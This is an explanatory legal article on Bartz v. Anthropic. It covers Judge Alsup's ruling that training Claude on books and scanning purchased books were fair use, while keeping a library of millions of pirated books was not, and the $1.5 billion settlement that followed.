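# Why Anthropic owed authors for pirated copies but not for training on books

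## The lawsuit and the copyright rules behind it

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit that three authors brought in August 2024 against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had copied their books and millions of others, many of them from pirate libraries, which are online collections of books copied without permission. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on that copying in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Fair use is a rule in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Alsup held that it covered copying books to train Claude and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. He held that it did not cover keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent company library, and he ordered a trial over those books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion instead of going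 to trial.

After Alsup retired, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors and publishers are to receive about $3,000 a book, according to the Associated Press story *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters, in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), called it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. Anthropic was exposed to a payment on this scale because of how it had got the books and because it kept them. Alsup had already excused the training, though headlines about pirated books "used to train" Claude can suggest that Anthropic paid because of it.

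### The authors and their complaint

Andrea Bartz writes thrillers, including *The Lost Night* and *The Herd*. Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson write nonfiction, including Graeber's *The Good Nurse* and Johnson's *The Feather Thief*. The three sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024 over nine of their books, and Fortune (2024) reported that it was the first case against the company from book authors. The suit was a class action, in which a few plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in the same position. The proposed class consisted of individuals, estates and literary trusts with registered copyrights in any book that Anthropic had used in training, research or development.

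At that stage the authors had only public information. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, 2024) started from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text that the nonprofit EleutherAI had released for training language models. The Pile included Books3, a set of 196,640 books that an independent developer, Shawn Presser, had taken from a pirate site. A December 2021 Anthropic research paper described a training dataset drawn mostly from the Pile, and in July 2024 a spokesperson confirmed to reporters that Anthropic had used the Pile for Claude. The authors inferred that Anthropic had pirated "hundreds of thousands" of books. Evidence that emerged during the lawsuit raised the figure to more than seven million copies.

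The complaint makes a single legal claim, that Anthropic infringed copyright by reproducing the books in datasets used for training. It treats the piracy as a step toward training and makes no separate claim about a company library. By the time Alsup ruled, the authors were arguing that the library was a separate use of their books, and that argument succeeded.

Bartz and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had paid hundreds of millions of dollars to license training material, while Anthropic had paid authors nothing. They feared that models like Claude would "dilute the commercial market" for human work, and gave the example of a man who had used Claude and ChatGPT to produce 97 books in under a year, spending six to eight hours on each and selling them for a few dollars apiece. This is an early statement of the theory lawyers now call market dilution, which holds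 that AI-written works harm authors by flooding the market, even when the output doesn't copy any particular book.

In December 2024 the authors filed a *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which added two companies, Andrea Bartz, Inc., and Johnson's MJ + KJ, Inc., as plaintiffs. The claims over Bartz's and Johnson's books came to depend on this change, because only the legal or "beneficial" owner of a right may sue over it. An author who has signed the right over to a publisher in return for royalties, for example, is a beneficial owner. Bartz had registered her novels with her company as the claimant, and Johnson had done the same with *The Feather Thief*. Alsup later found that the companies, rather than Bartz and Johnson themselves, held the relevant rights in those two authors' pirated books. Graeber held the rights in his own books himself.

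### How Anthropic acquired its books

Alsup's fair use ruling gives the history of the acquisitions. A month later, his *Order on Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) added more about the downloading.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. That month or the next, one of them, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of books that he knew were pirated.

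In June 2021 Mann turned to Library Genesis, or LibGen, a far larger pirate library, and obtained at least five million copies. He used BitTorrent, which copies files directly from other users' computers, because the authorities were closing down centrally hosted pirate sites. The copies were ordinary ebook files, generally with covers, and Anthropic also downloaded a catalogue of titles, authors and ISBNs.

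Anthropic's last pirate source was the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi, in July 2022. PiLiMi was a copy of Z-Library, a pirate site that had begun as a copy of LibGen and that the FBI shut down. When a cofounder saw that PiLiMi was ready to download, he messaged his colleagues "just in time!", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved". Because Z-Library had started from LibGen, Anthropic's engineers compared PiLiMi's seven million copies with the five million they already had and took only those missing from LibGen, at least two million.

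The seven million copies included duplicates, which matters because the law sets damages per work, not per copy. Neither side counted the duplicates systematically, but in a test of 82 popular titles, each of the three collections contained between 65 and 78. Anthropic's lawyers assumed five million different works when estimating the company's potential damages.

In 2024 Anthropic began buying books instead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of training discussed what it would cost to buy every book in LibGen and how likely each was to be for sale. In February the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". His team spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand, which it bought in bulk from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned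 the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic bought all nine of the plaintiffs' books, including those it had already pirated.

Anthropic put the complete pirated and scanned files (the library copies) into a central collection that staff called a "research library". It planned to "store everything forever", whether or not a book proved useful for training. Engineers then picked sets of books from the library and made many further copies (the training copies) to prepare data for particular models and to train them.

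### Why Anthropic pirated books, and why it stopped

Alsup found that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog".

As the company grew, staff became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but they kept the files. After Anthropic stopped training on pirated copies, its models had what an internal document called a "performance hit", and the company looked for books at least as good as those it had given up. The buying programme came partly out of that search.

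The drop in performance supports both Anthropic's position that it had good reason to train on books and the authors' position that their writing was worth a great deal to the company. Alsup accepted that Anthropic valued books like theirs for the quality of the prose, because customers wanted Claude to write well. He also accepted that Anthropic could have managed without any books, at a higher cost, by paying staff writers to produce good examples and running more rounds of training.

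Anthropic could also have licensed books, but it made little effort to do so. In spring 2024 Turvey sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licences for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another large technology company soon signed one with a major publisher. Publishers Weekly suggested that Alsup may have been referring to deals involving HarperCollins and Wiley.

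No jury ever tested this account. Alsup ruled before trial, and on the pirated copies he accepted the authors' version of the facts. Still, the most damaging parts come from Anthropic's own messages and documents, which would have been hard to explain away in court. Alsup decided whether the library was fair use by looking at what Anthropic had done with the books, not at its motives. The motives would have mattered at the next stage, when a jury would have decided whether the infringement was wilful and how much Anthropic should pay.

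### The right to copy and the price of infringing it

Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives copyright owners several exclusive rights. The authors accused Anthropic of violating only the first, the right to reproduce the work in copies. Violating that right does not require a sale. The US Copyright Office's *Reproduction of Copyrighted Works by Educators and Librarians* reprints a 1976 House committee report on the Act, which gives the example of a printer who infringes by making copies of a book without selling any. So Anthropic's copying was infringement even if its library stayed inside the company, unless an exception applied.

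A copyright owner who wins has a choice of remedies. One is to recover the actual loss together with the infringer's profits from the infringement. The other is statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work within limits fixed by law, for which the owner need not prove any loss at all. The US Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, the part of the Act on remedies, gives the limits:

| Finding | Who must prove it | Award per work |
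|---|---|---|
| Infringement | Copyright owner | $750 to $30,000 |
| Wilful infringement | Copyright owner | Up to $150,000 |
| Innocent infringement: the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing | Infringer | As little as $200 |

Within these limits, the court awards what it "considers just". It makes one award per work, however many copies the infringer made. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Bartz's *The Herd* in its library, and her company would have received a single award for all five.

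For a pirated ebook, the actual loss might be little more than the price of the book, but the statutory minimum is $750, and a class action multiplies that by the number of works in the class. The settlement's roughly $3,000 per book is about four times that minimum. Anthropic would have had great difficulty qualifying for the reduced $200 minimum because Mann knew the books were pirated when he downloaded them. The Act cancels statutory damages for some infringers who reasonably believed that their copying was fair use, but this protection covers only nonprofit educational institutions, libraries and archives, their staff, and public broadcasters. Anthropic is a commercial company, although it called its collection a research library. Alsup warned that buying a book after pirating it would not undo the liability, though it might affect the size of the award.

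### Fair use and who has to prove it

Anthropic defended all of this as fair use. Section 107 of the Act lists some typical purposes of fair use, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and four factors for a court to consider. The explanations below follow the US Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use*.

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Courts look more kindly on nonprofit and educational uses than on commercial ones, although a commercial use can still be fair. They also ask whether the use is "transformative", a word that does not appear in section 107. A transformative use adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and does not stand in for the original.
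2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Novels and songs get more protection than technical articles or news items, and unpublished work gets more than published work.
3. **The amount taken.** Copying a large part of a work counts against fair use, and so can copying a small part if it is the heart of the work. Even so, courts have sometimes found it fair to copy the whole of a work.
4. **The effect on the market.** A court asks whether the use displaces sales of the original, and what harm would follow if everyone did the same.

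Judges weigh these four factors together, with no set formula. The House committee wrote in 1976 that "no real definition of the concept has ever emerged", and it declined to supply one because it wanted courts to stay free to adapt the rule case by case, especially in a period of rapid technological change. Judges can therefore consider the same factors and disagree, as they have since done about AI training.

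Before weighing the factors, a court has to decide what the use is, and most of the money in this case depended on that question. Anthropic said it had copied the books only to train language models. On that view, the pirated downloads were a step toward training, and whatever justified the training also justified them. The authors said there were at least two uses: building a permanent library of books that might be useful later, and training particular models on selections from it. If they were right, the library needed its own justification. Alsup agreed with the authors and went through the factors separately for the training copies, the scanned purchases and the pirated library copies. He could therefore excuse the training and still leave Anthropic facing a trial.

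Because fair use is a defence, Anthropic had to prove it. The company asked for summary judgment on the issue before Alsup had decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, which a judge may give when the undisputed facts entitle one side to win on a point of law. Because Anthropic had asked for it, Alsup had to resolve every factual doubt in the authors' favour.

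Gaps in the evidence hurt Anthropic for the same reason. The company argued that it needed the pirated copies for training, yet it resisted disclosing which copies it had trained on. It handed over a spreadsheet showing the mix of data used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025. Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic".

These rules strengthen Anthropic's win on training, because Alsup found fair use even after assuming, as the authors contended, that the finished models had memorised the books almost word for word and that the authors could have developed a market in training licences. The authors had not asked for summary judgment themselves, and if they had, Alsup would have had to read the evidence in Anthropic's favour. So he rejected the company's fair use defence for the pirated library but did not enter judgment against it, and left the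 pirated copies and the damages for trial.

The authors also limited their case in a way that helped Anthropic. They challenged the copying of their books to train the models, but never alleged that Claude had given a user an infringing copy of any of them. Alsup noted that Anthropic used software to filter out infringing text before it reached users. He wrote that infringing output would have made this "a different case", which the authors could still bring if the facts ever supported it. His ruling on training therefore concerns copies that no one alleged had left the company.

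## The copies used to train Claude

Before training Claude on books from its library, Anthropic's engineers converted the text into a form that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system underlying Claude, could learn from, making new copies in the process. In his fair use order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup divided this copying into four steps. Anthropic admitted that it had copied each book so many times that it would be impractical even to estimate the number.

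### From library file to trained model

Engineers first checked the books and their catalogue entries for language, subject and whether the authors were famous. They then assembled "data mixes" for training, and compared how models did with more books, fewer books or different ones. Anthropic trained different models on different selections, including two on different subsets of the scanned books. It also took selections from all three pirate collections. Alsup counted at least two from LibGen and four from PiLiMi, and an expert for the authors found two more from PiLiMi.

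For each book they selected, the engineers put a working copy of the library file in the training set. They then made a cleaned copy without page numbers, headers, footers and other text of little value. At this point they could also delete duplicates or drop a whole category of books.

Anthropic then made a tokenized copy. A language model works with numbers, so Anthropic divided the text into short runs of characters, called tokens, and gave each a number from a dictionary it had made. It also reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study". During training, Anthropic repeatedly copied the tokenized text as the model learned, by trial and error, how trillions of word fragments from books, websites and other sources related to each other. Anthropic's *Motion for an Order Permitting Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), a request to appeal before trial, adds that the company converted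 tokens into vectors, which are mathematical representations of how words relate to each other, and that training adjusted the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes.

The last copy was the one the two sides could have disputed. The authors argued that the finished model kept a "compressed" copy of each book, because it had mapped the relationships between words so completely that it could have recited the text almost word for word. Alsup found that at least one book by each of the three authors had gone through every step.

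### Memorised books that never reached users

Alsup assumed, without finding, that the models had memorised the books. The authors had some evidence of this, including a document with the line that the models "memorize[d] A LOT, like A LOT".

This was a large concession to the authors, because a model that can recite a novel looks very much like a copy of it. Alsup decided it made no difference, because the text had not reached users. Anthropic's software filtered both what users typed and what the model wrote back, and he saw no exact copy or "substantial knock-off" in the evidence.

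He compared the filters to the limits in Google Books. Google had scanned entire books for its search engine but restricted how much of each book a user could see, so nobody could use it to read the book. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that this was fair use. By the same logic, Anthropic could hold a complete copy inside its model as long as the public couldn't access it.

*Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, interprets Alsup's repeated warnings about infringing output as a hint about other pending cases, such as the one against the image generator Midjourney.

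Neither side raised any copies of books that the filtering software itself might have used, and Alsup's ruling did not address them. Six weeks later, Anthropic's lawyers wrote in a footnote to its *Reply in Support of Motion for an Order Permitting Interlocutory Appeal* (2025) that the company used the LibGen books to run a "recitation checker", which helps stop Claude from producing copyrighted language. They wanted to show that everything in the library served the development of Anthropic's models. No court tested the claim about the checker, but if it is true, the safeguard that helped Anthropic win on training relied on pirated books that the company had kept.

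The authors did not sue over Claude's output, and they told the court that they were suing only over reproduction. Copyright owners have a separate right over derivative works, such as translations and abridgements, and a tokenized book, or a book compressed into a model, is arguably a derivative work. Alsup did not decide whether limiting the case to reproduction mattered for these copies, since Anthropic hadn't relied on that limit and he had found the use transformative anyway.

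### Are models like readers?

Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative" under the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. People buy books to read them, but Anthropic used the books to work out statistical relationships between pieces of text, so that a model could respond to new prompts with new writing. Alsup rejected all three of the authors' arguments against this view.

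The plaintiffs first argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, so they could refuse permission. Alsup accepted the comparison but used it to reject their argument. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but making them pay each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable".

The authors also said that Anthropic wanted its models to absorb the creative parts of their books, as well as the facts and ideas that anyone may use. Alsup treated this as a repeat of their earlier argument. He reasoned that someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe, because copyright does not cover methods, concepts or principles. Claude had not given the public any one book's creative elements, or even any one author's recognisable style.

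Finally, the authors argued that computers should not be free to do whatever people do. They cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a federal judge had rejected a fair use defence for an AI legal search tool. An appeals court later upheld that decision, in September 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Alsup replied that the tool in that case wrote nothing new and did the same job as the service whose material it had learned from. He thought *White v. West Publishing* (2014), in which a New York judge had found fair use, was closer to Anthropic's case. But *White* was about lawyers' briefs in searchable databases, so it offers only limited support for a fair use defence of a model that writes.

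The comparison with readers has drawn a lot of criticism. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, objected that people often read with no intention of writing anything. In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, it also argued that the speed and scale at which AI systems memorise and reproduce work make the comparison absurd. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), the US Copyright Office similarly considers that fair use has limits even for human learners, and that machine learning differs from human learning in precision, speed and scale in ways that matter to copyright.

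These critics have found a gap in Alsup's reasoning. He explained why *Ross* was a different case, but not why a company's software should have the same freedom as a person with a book. A person who reads a novel makes no copy of it in the legal sense, even if they remember every word. Anthropic made many copies and needed fair use to excuse them. So although the comparison can show that learning from books is a legitimate purpose, it can't show that copying them for that purpose is fair.

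The ruling may not depend on the comparison, because Alsup had two other reasons for his decision: the models produced new text, and no infringing text reached the public. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) treats the comparison as dicta, meaning remarks not necessary to the decision. That seems right for anything Alsup implied about whether Claude's own writing is transformative, since nobody had challenged that writing. It is harder to accept for the comparison itself, because he used the comparison to answer two of the authors' three arguments.

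### The dispute over *Warhol*

Alsup's critics also accuse him of misreading *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court's most recent major decision on fair use. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and Warhol's foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. In 2023 the Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith despite Warhol's new style, because both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince and the foundation's use was commercial.

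The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for writers, argues in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that being transformative is a matter of degree, which judges have to weigh against the commercial character of the use and the other three factors. In the Guild's view, Alsup found with little explanation that training was transformative and then let that finding decide everything else. The Copyright Alliance adds that a use can't be transformative if it ultimately serves the same purpose as the original, even when the output infringes nothing. It cites a report in which the Copyright Office wrote that using "vast troves of copyrighted works" commercially to make competing content exceeds the established limits of fair use, especially when the developer got the works illegally.

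Alsup relied on *Warhol* for the rule that a judge must examine each use of a work separately. This hurt Anthropic, because it meant that the training did not excuse the pirated library. He also took from *Warhol* the idea that a copier who could have managed without a particular work needs an especially good justification. In his view, the purpose of training Anthropic's models on the books was to "create something different", not to replace them.

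Who is right about purpose depends on how broadly it is described. When a customer uses Claude to write a thriller, the purpose can look the same as that of the original books, which is to entertain readers. But the purpose looks very different if the relevant use is the training itself, which calculates how the words in a book relate to each other. Alsup chose this narrower description because the authors had challenged only what went into the models.

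His critics have a stronger case on commercial use. Claude was bringing in more than a billion dollars a year, yet Alsup did not weigh this when he applied the first factor to training. He discussed Anthropic's commercial status only in connection with the scanned books, where he called it "indicative, not dispositive". He wrote there that the most important question was whether Anthropic had exploited anything that the law reserves to the copyright owner. He could have said the same about training but didn't, which would have given the authors an argument on appeal.

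### Copying whole books

Alsup counted the second factor, the nature of the work, against Anthropic because the company had chosen the authors' books for their prose. But he thought this factor mainly helped in applying the others, and it had little effect on the result.

The third factor, the amount taken, also seemed to weigh against Anthropic because it had copied the books in full. Alsup began by following the Google Books decision, writing that what counts is how much of the text becomes available to the public as a possible substitute for the original. None of the authors' text had become available in this way.

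The judge said the authors had "a stronger point" about necessity. He agreed that fair use is strongest when someone can achieve a worthwhile purpose only by borrowing from a specific work, and weakest when they could do without it. He also accepted that Anthropic could have used other books, or none. But the legal test is whether the copying was "reasonably necessary" for the purpose, and he stressed that this is a lower standard than "strictly necessary".

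Alsup then considered how much text training requires. Each model needed billions of words. That would have taken millions of books if Anthropic had used only books, and hundreds of thousands even if most of the text had come from other sources. The authors argued that if Anthropic could manage with the smaller number, it could manage with no books, or at least without theirs. He answered that since Anthropic reasonably needed so many books, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next".

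This reasoning puts an individual author in a difficult position. No single book matters much to a model trained on so much text, so every author could truthfully tell Anthropic that it didn't need theirs. If that were enough to defeat fair use, Anthropic could not have used any of the books without permission. Alsup avoided this by judging the need for the books as a whole. As a result, the scale of the copying helped to justify copying each book, though one might have expected it to count against Anthropic. His second reason was that training on good writing brought benefits without revealing any of that writing to the public.

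### Competing books and the schoolchildren

On the fourth factor, market harm, the authors said training would lead to a flood of competing books and cost them the fees AI companies would otherwise pay to train on their work.

Alsup assumed that training Claude would lead to many more works competing with the authors' books, but he held that this did not count against fair use. He compared their complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". The purpose of the Copyright Act, he wrote, is to encourage original work and "not to protect authors against competition".

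For this, Alsup relied on *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California. Accolade had bought Sega's game cartridges and copied the code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court ruled this fair use even though the new games would compete with Sega's. The case supports Alsup's general point because it distinguishes losing sales to a copy from losing them to a new product. But Accolade was looking for technical requirements, which copyright does not protect. Anthropic wanted the books for their prose, so the authors had a better argument than Sega that a rival was benefiting from protected material.

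Two days after Alsup's ruling, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt" because one person with an AI model could produce countless competing works. The Authors Guild and the Copyright Alliance agree with him. The Guild says that books and articles written with Claude already compete with the originals, and that Alsup failed to consider the harm.

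More evidence of the damage would not have changed Alsup's mind, because he had already assumed there would be an "explosion" of competing books. He and his critics disagree about what sort of harm the law recognises. The Act favours the critics in that it tells courts to consider the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of" the work, without limiting this to sales lost to copies. Alsup's reading fits the rest of copyright law, under which an author has no claim against a rival who writes competing books, however many, without copying. But Anthropic's case differs from that rival's because it did copy books, at an earlier stage, to build the tool.

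The Copyright Alliance argues that each copy made in training violates the owner's right of reproduction, and that this violation itself harms the book's market and value, whatever the model later writes. But every fair use defence involves copying without permission. If the unauthorised copy were enough to prove market harm, the fourth factor would count against every defendant.

### Who may charge for training?

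Anthropic told Alsup that a market in training licences was unrealistic because negotiating with rightsholders would cost more than the books were worth to it. It said it would therefore stop negotiating or stop developing the technology. The authors said such a market was already emerging. Alsup thought the evidence could support either side and assumed the authors were right, but he still ruled against them because, he wrote, a market for that use "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

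The Authors Guild accuses Judge Alsup of ignoring a licensing market that already exists. That is not quite fair, since his account of the facts mentions that another technology company had signed a deal with a major publisher. His point was that the authors had no right to the money even if such deals were common. The Copyright Alliance addresses this legal point more directly, noting that the Copyright Act refers to potential markets. In its view, a court therefore has to consider licence fees that authors could earn in future, even if nobody had thought of training licences when the books came out.

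The authors had a precedent on their side in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, where an appeals court held in 1994 that the oil company's photocopying of scientific articles was not fair use, partly because publishers lost licence fees. Alsup answered that the fees in *Texaco* were for a use that the law reserved to the copyright owner, but that authors could not expect to control training.

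This answer is somewhat circular. The authors can't count lost licence fees if training is fair use, but whether it is fair use depends partly on whether they have lost anything that counts. The problem predates Alsup. If a court counted every fee an owner might have charged, hardly any use would be fair, because owners could always say they would have sold a licence, but if it counted none, the fourth factor would cover little more than lost sales. Alsup avoided the circularity by relying on the first factor. Because he had already decided that training was transformative, he treated licences for it as outside the authors' rights. His critics think this is the mistake that *Warhol* was supposed to prevent.

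Both groups also complain that Alsup ruled too soon, before the parties had finished gathering evidence. The Copyright Alliance calculates that he spent one page, or 3 percent of the decision, on the harm that training might do to the market. Under Alsup's view of the law, the missing evidence could not have helped the authors, since he had already assumed the important facts in their favour. It would have mattered if an appeals court had disagreed with him about the law, because the judges would then have had few facts about market harm to consider. The Authors Guild was confident that an appeals court would reverse him, but Anthropic settled before one could consider the question.

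### Did Anthropic have to buy the books first?

Many accounts of the case say that Alsup approved training only on books that Anthropic had obtained lawfully. In June 2025, Publishers Weekly's *Federal judge rules AI training is fair use in Anthropic copyright case* referred to training on "legally acquired" books. *Fair use or foul play?* (2025), a post on the legal blog IP Update, limited the ruling to "lawfully acquired" material, as did *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Some accounts go further, such as a table in *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) that lists training on pirated books as "not transformative", as though Alsup had ruled it unlawful.

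Alsup's own words contain no such limit. He wrote that "the copies used to train specific LLMs were justified as a fair use", and in his conclusion he granted summary judgment "that the training use was a fair use". He discussed the purchased and pirated library copies separately under three of the four factors, but he analyzed the training copies together, even though he had already found that some of them came from Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. He did reject Anthropic's position "that the pirated library copies must be treated as training copies".

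The Authors Guild concluded that Alsup had approved training on books "however obtained", even though a narrower reading would have favoured authors. The US Copyright Office's official summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, does not limit the training ruling to purchased books. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* reports that at a hearing about a month before the ruling, Alsup said he was leaning towards finding that Anthropic had infringed by making the first pirated copies, but that its later use of the material for training was fair.

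The misunderstanding probably comes from another part of the order. Alsup doubted that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when they could have bought or borrowed it. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the person immediately used the copy for a transformative purpose and then threw it away. But he added that he "need not decide this case on that rule", because Anthropic had kept its copies. The commentary *Judge Alsup's Solomonic judgment on fair use in AI training* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) interpreted the passage as strongly suggesting that using pirated copies should rule out fair use for AI training.

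That goes further than what Alsup wrote. His doubts were about the first copy, downloaded from the pirate site. A training copy made from it is a separate copy with a separate purpose, and he had held that this purpose was fair. If another court adopted his view of piracy, a company that trained on pirated books could win on the training but still have to pay for the downloads. The common summary misstates what Alsup decided, though it is sound advice for a company that wants to avoid being sued.

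Anthropic rejected even his doubts about the downloads. MediaPost's *Anthropic Presses For Fast Appeal In Copyright Fight* quotes the company's argument that fair use always concerns people who lack permission, so a third party's earlier piracy "has no bearing on the analysis".

The ruling leaves some uncertainty about pirated sources because nobody established which pirated books Anthropic had trained on. In *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2025), Alsup complained that the company had "refused to come clean" about this, and he thought most of the pirated books might never have been used to train a model. Even for the three authors' books, he did not specify whether the training copies came from pirated or scanned files, and Anthropic had both for six of the nine titles. His judgment on training also applied only to the named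 plaintiffs, since he had not yet approved a class. A company that trained only on pirated books could quote his general wording, but it could not cite a particular book that he had traced from a pirate site into a model.

The answer made little difference to Anthropic's own liability. When Alsup allowed the class action to go ahead in July, he wrote that the company was liable for its pirated copies "regardless of whether they were used for training". A jury could still take the training into account when it set the damages.

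## The printed books Anthropic bought and scanned

The authors accepted that Anthropic had bought the printed books lawfully, but objected that it had scanned them into digital files without permission. Alsup ruled that the scanning was also fair use, for a reason unrelated to language models.

### Project Panama

Anthropic tried to keep the scanning quiet. An internal planning document, unsealed in January 2026, described "Project Panama" as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and continued, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Price (2026), *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan*, reproduces both lines from a Washington Post article on the court filings. The company spent tens of millions of dollars on the project within about a year, according to another extract from the article in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan*.

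Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know* lists libraries, online second-hand sellers and used bookshops such as the Strand among the sources of the books. Anthropic's proposal to scanning contractors called for converting between 500,000 and two million books in six months. The scanning was "destructive" because a hydraulic machine first cut off the bindings so that the loose pages could go through a fast scanner.

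Each book became a PDF with images of its pages and searchable text, and Anthropic made its own catalogue of these files.

### One file in place of one book

As with the pirated books, Anthropic defended the scanning as a step toward training, and the authors called it a separate use. In his order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup agreed that it was a separate use, but he found that converting a printed book to save space and make it searchable was transformative "for that reason alone". By this reasoning, the scans would have been lawful even if Anthropic had never trained a model on them.

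He started from the first sale doctrine in section 109 of the Copyright Act, which lets someone who owns a lawfully made copy of a book resell it, give it away or destroy it without asking the copyright owner. Anthropic could therefore have kept its millions of printed books on shelves for staff to consult. But section 109 gives no right to make another copy, so Anthropic still needed fair use to excuse the scanning.

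Alsup was persuaded because the file replaced the book. Anthropic still had only one copy after the scan, and there was no evidence that it had shown, shared or sold the file to anyone outside the company. He also thought the change took nothing creative from the authors. Scanning saved space and made the text searchable, but the space a book takes up is a property of the paper, and searching gives information about the text.

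Alsup acknowledged that the contractors might have made more than one copy of each book while producing the final file, but neither side had raised the issue. He declined to approve copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them.

### The cases on changing format

Alsup relied on older cases about copying a work into a new format. In *Texaco*, the case about an oil company's photocopies of scientific articles, Judge Pierre Leval ruled against the company in 1992. But he remarked that copying the articles onto microfilm to save space might have been a persuasive transformative use. The appeals court said something similar about copying done mainly to reduce bulk. Texaco lost because its main purpose was different, so neither court had to rule on that kind of copying.

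In *Sony Betamax* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes at home and watch them later. The Court expected that most viewers would not pass the recordings on. In *Google Books*, Leval, by then an appeals judge, held that scanning printed books to let the public search them was transformative. Alsup thought Anthropic's scanning was more clearly transformative than the copying in any of these cases, because each had involved at least one extra copy.

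For contrast, he cited *Napster*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against a music file-sharing service in 2001. The service spread millions of copies among strangers, though Napster had described some of its users' copying as "space-shifting", meaning they were moving music they already owned to another device or format.

The earlier cases support Alsup on keeping copies private, but give him less support on the benefit of the new format. Google's scans gave the public a new way to find out what was in books, while Anthropic's gave its own staff a more convenient library. In *Sony*, broadcasters had already invited the viewers to watch for free. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz notes in his TechnoLlama blog post *Fahrenheit 451 or Rainbows End* that US law has no general exception for converting works to a new format,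 and that there is surprisingly little legal authority even for digitising an LP that you own.

### Could the authors charge more for a digital copy?

The authors might have wanted to charge Anthropic more for digital books than for printed ones. Alsup assumed they could have done so if he had forbidden the scanning, but held that copyright did not entitle them to that extra income. He relied on *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), where the Supreme Court wrote that the Constitution's copyright clause does not suggest a right to "divide markets" or to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

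*Kirtsaeng* is weaker support than it looks because the student in that case had not copied anything. He bought textbooks cheaply abroad and resold them in the United States. Publishers routinely sell printed and electronic editions separately, which they can do because buying one does not ordinarily entitle the customer to make the other. Alsup's answer therefore depends on treating the scan as the same copy in a different form. If it is a new copy, the authors had a reasonable claim to be paid for it.

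Alsup's findings on the scanned books under the four factors were:

| Factor | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strongly favours fair use | The file replaced the paper, saved space and allowed searching |
| Nature of the work | Slightly against | The books contained creative expression |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Keeping a whole book in digital form requires copying all of it |
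| Market effect | Neutral | Authors may have lost digital sales, but had no right to prevent the format change |

On the fourth factor, Alsup assumed that Anthropic would have bought digital copies directly from the authors if it had been unable to get used printed ones. The authors warned that digital files are easier to pass on than paper. He answered that extensive disclosure of evidence had revealed nothing to suggest that Anthropic intended to distribute the files or could not protect them from outsiders. If copies did get out, the authors could sue over those.

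Alsup did not explain why this made the factor neutral. When he considered training, he also assumed that authors would lose income, yet he counted the factor in Anthropic's favour. Perhaps the difference was that the scanning reduced sales of actual books, which are closer to what copyright protects than fees for training.

### When the Internet Archive lent its scans

Nine months before Alsup's ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, took a much less favourable view of scanning in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Internet Archive, a nonprofit, scanned printed books and lent the files to the public for free. Four publishers sued over 127 titles. The Archive kept the printed books in storage and normally lent only as many digital copies of a title at once as it or its partner libraries held on paper. For about three months in 2020,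 during the pandemic, it dropped that limit and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same title at once.

The court ruled for the publishers on both the normal lending and the pandemic programme, even though it accepted that the Archive's use was non-commercial. People borrowed the files to read the books, which is what the publishers' own ebooks were for.

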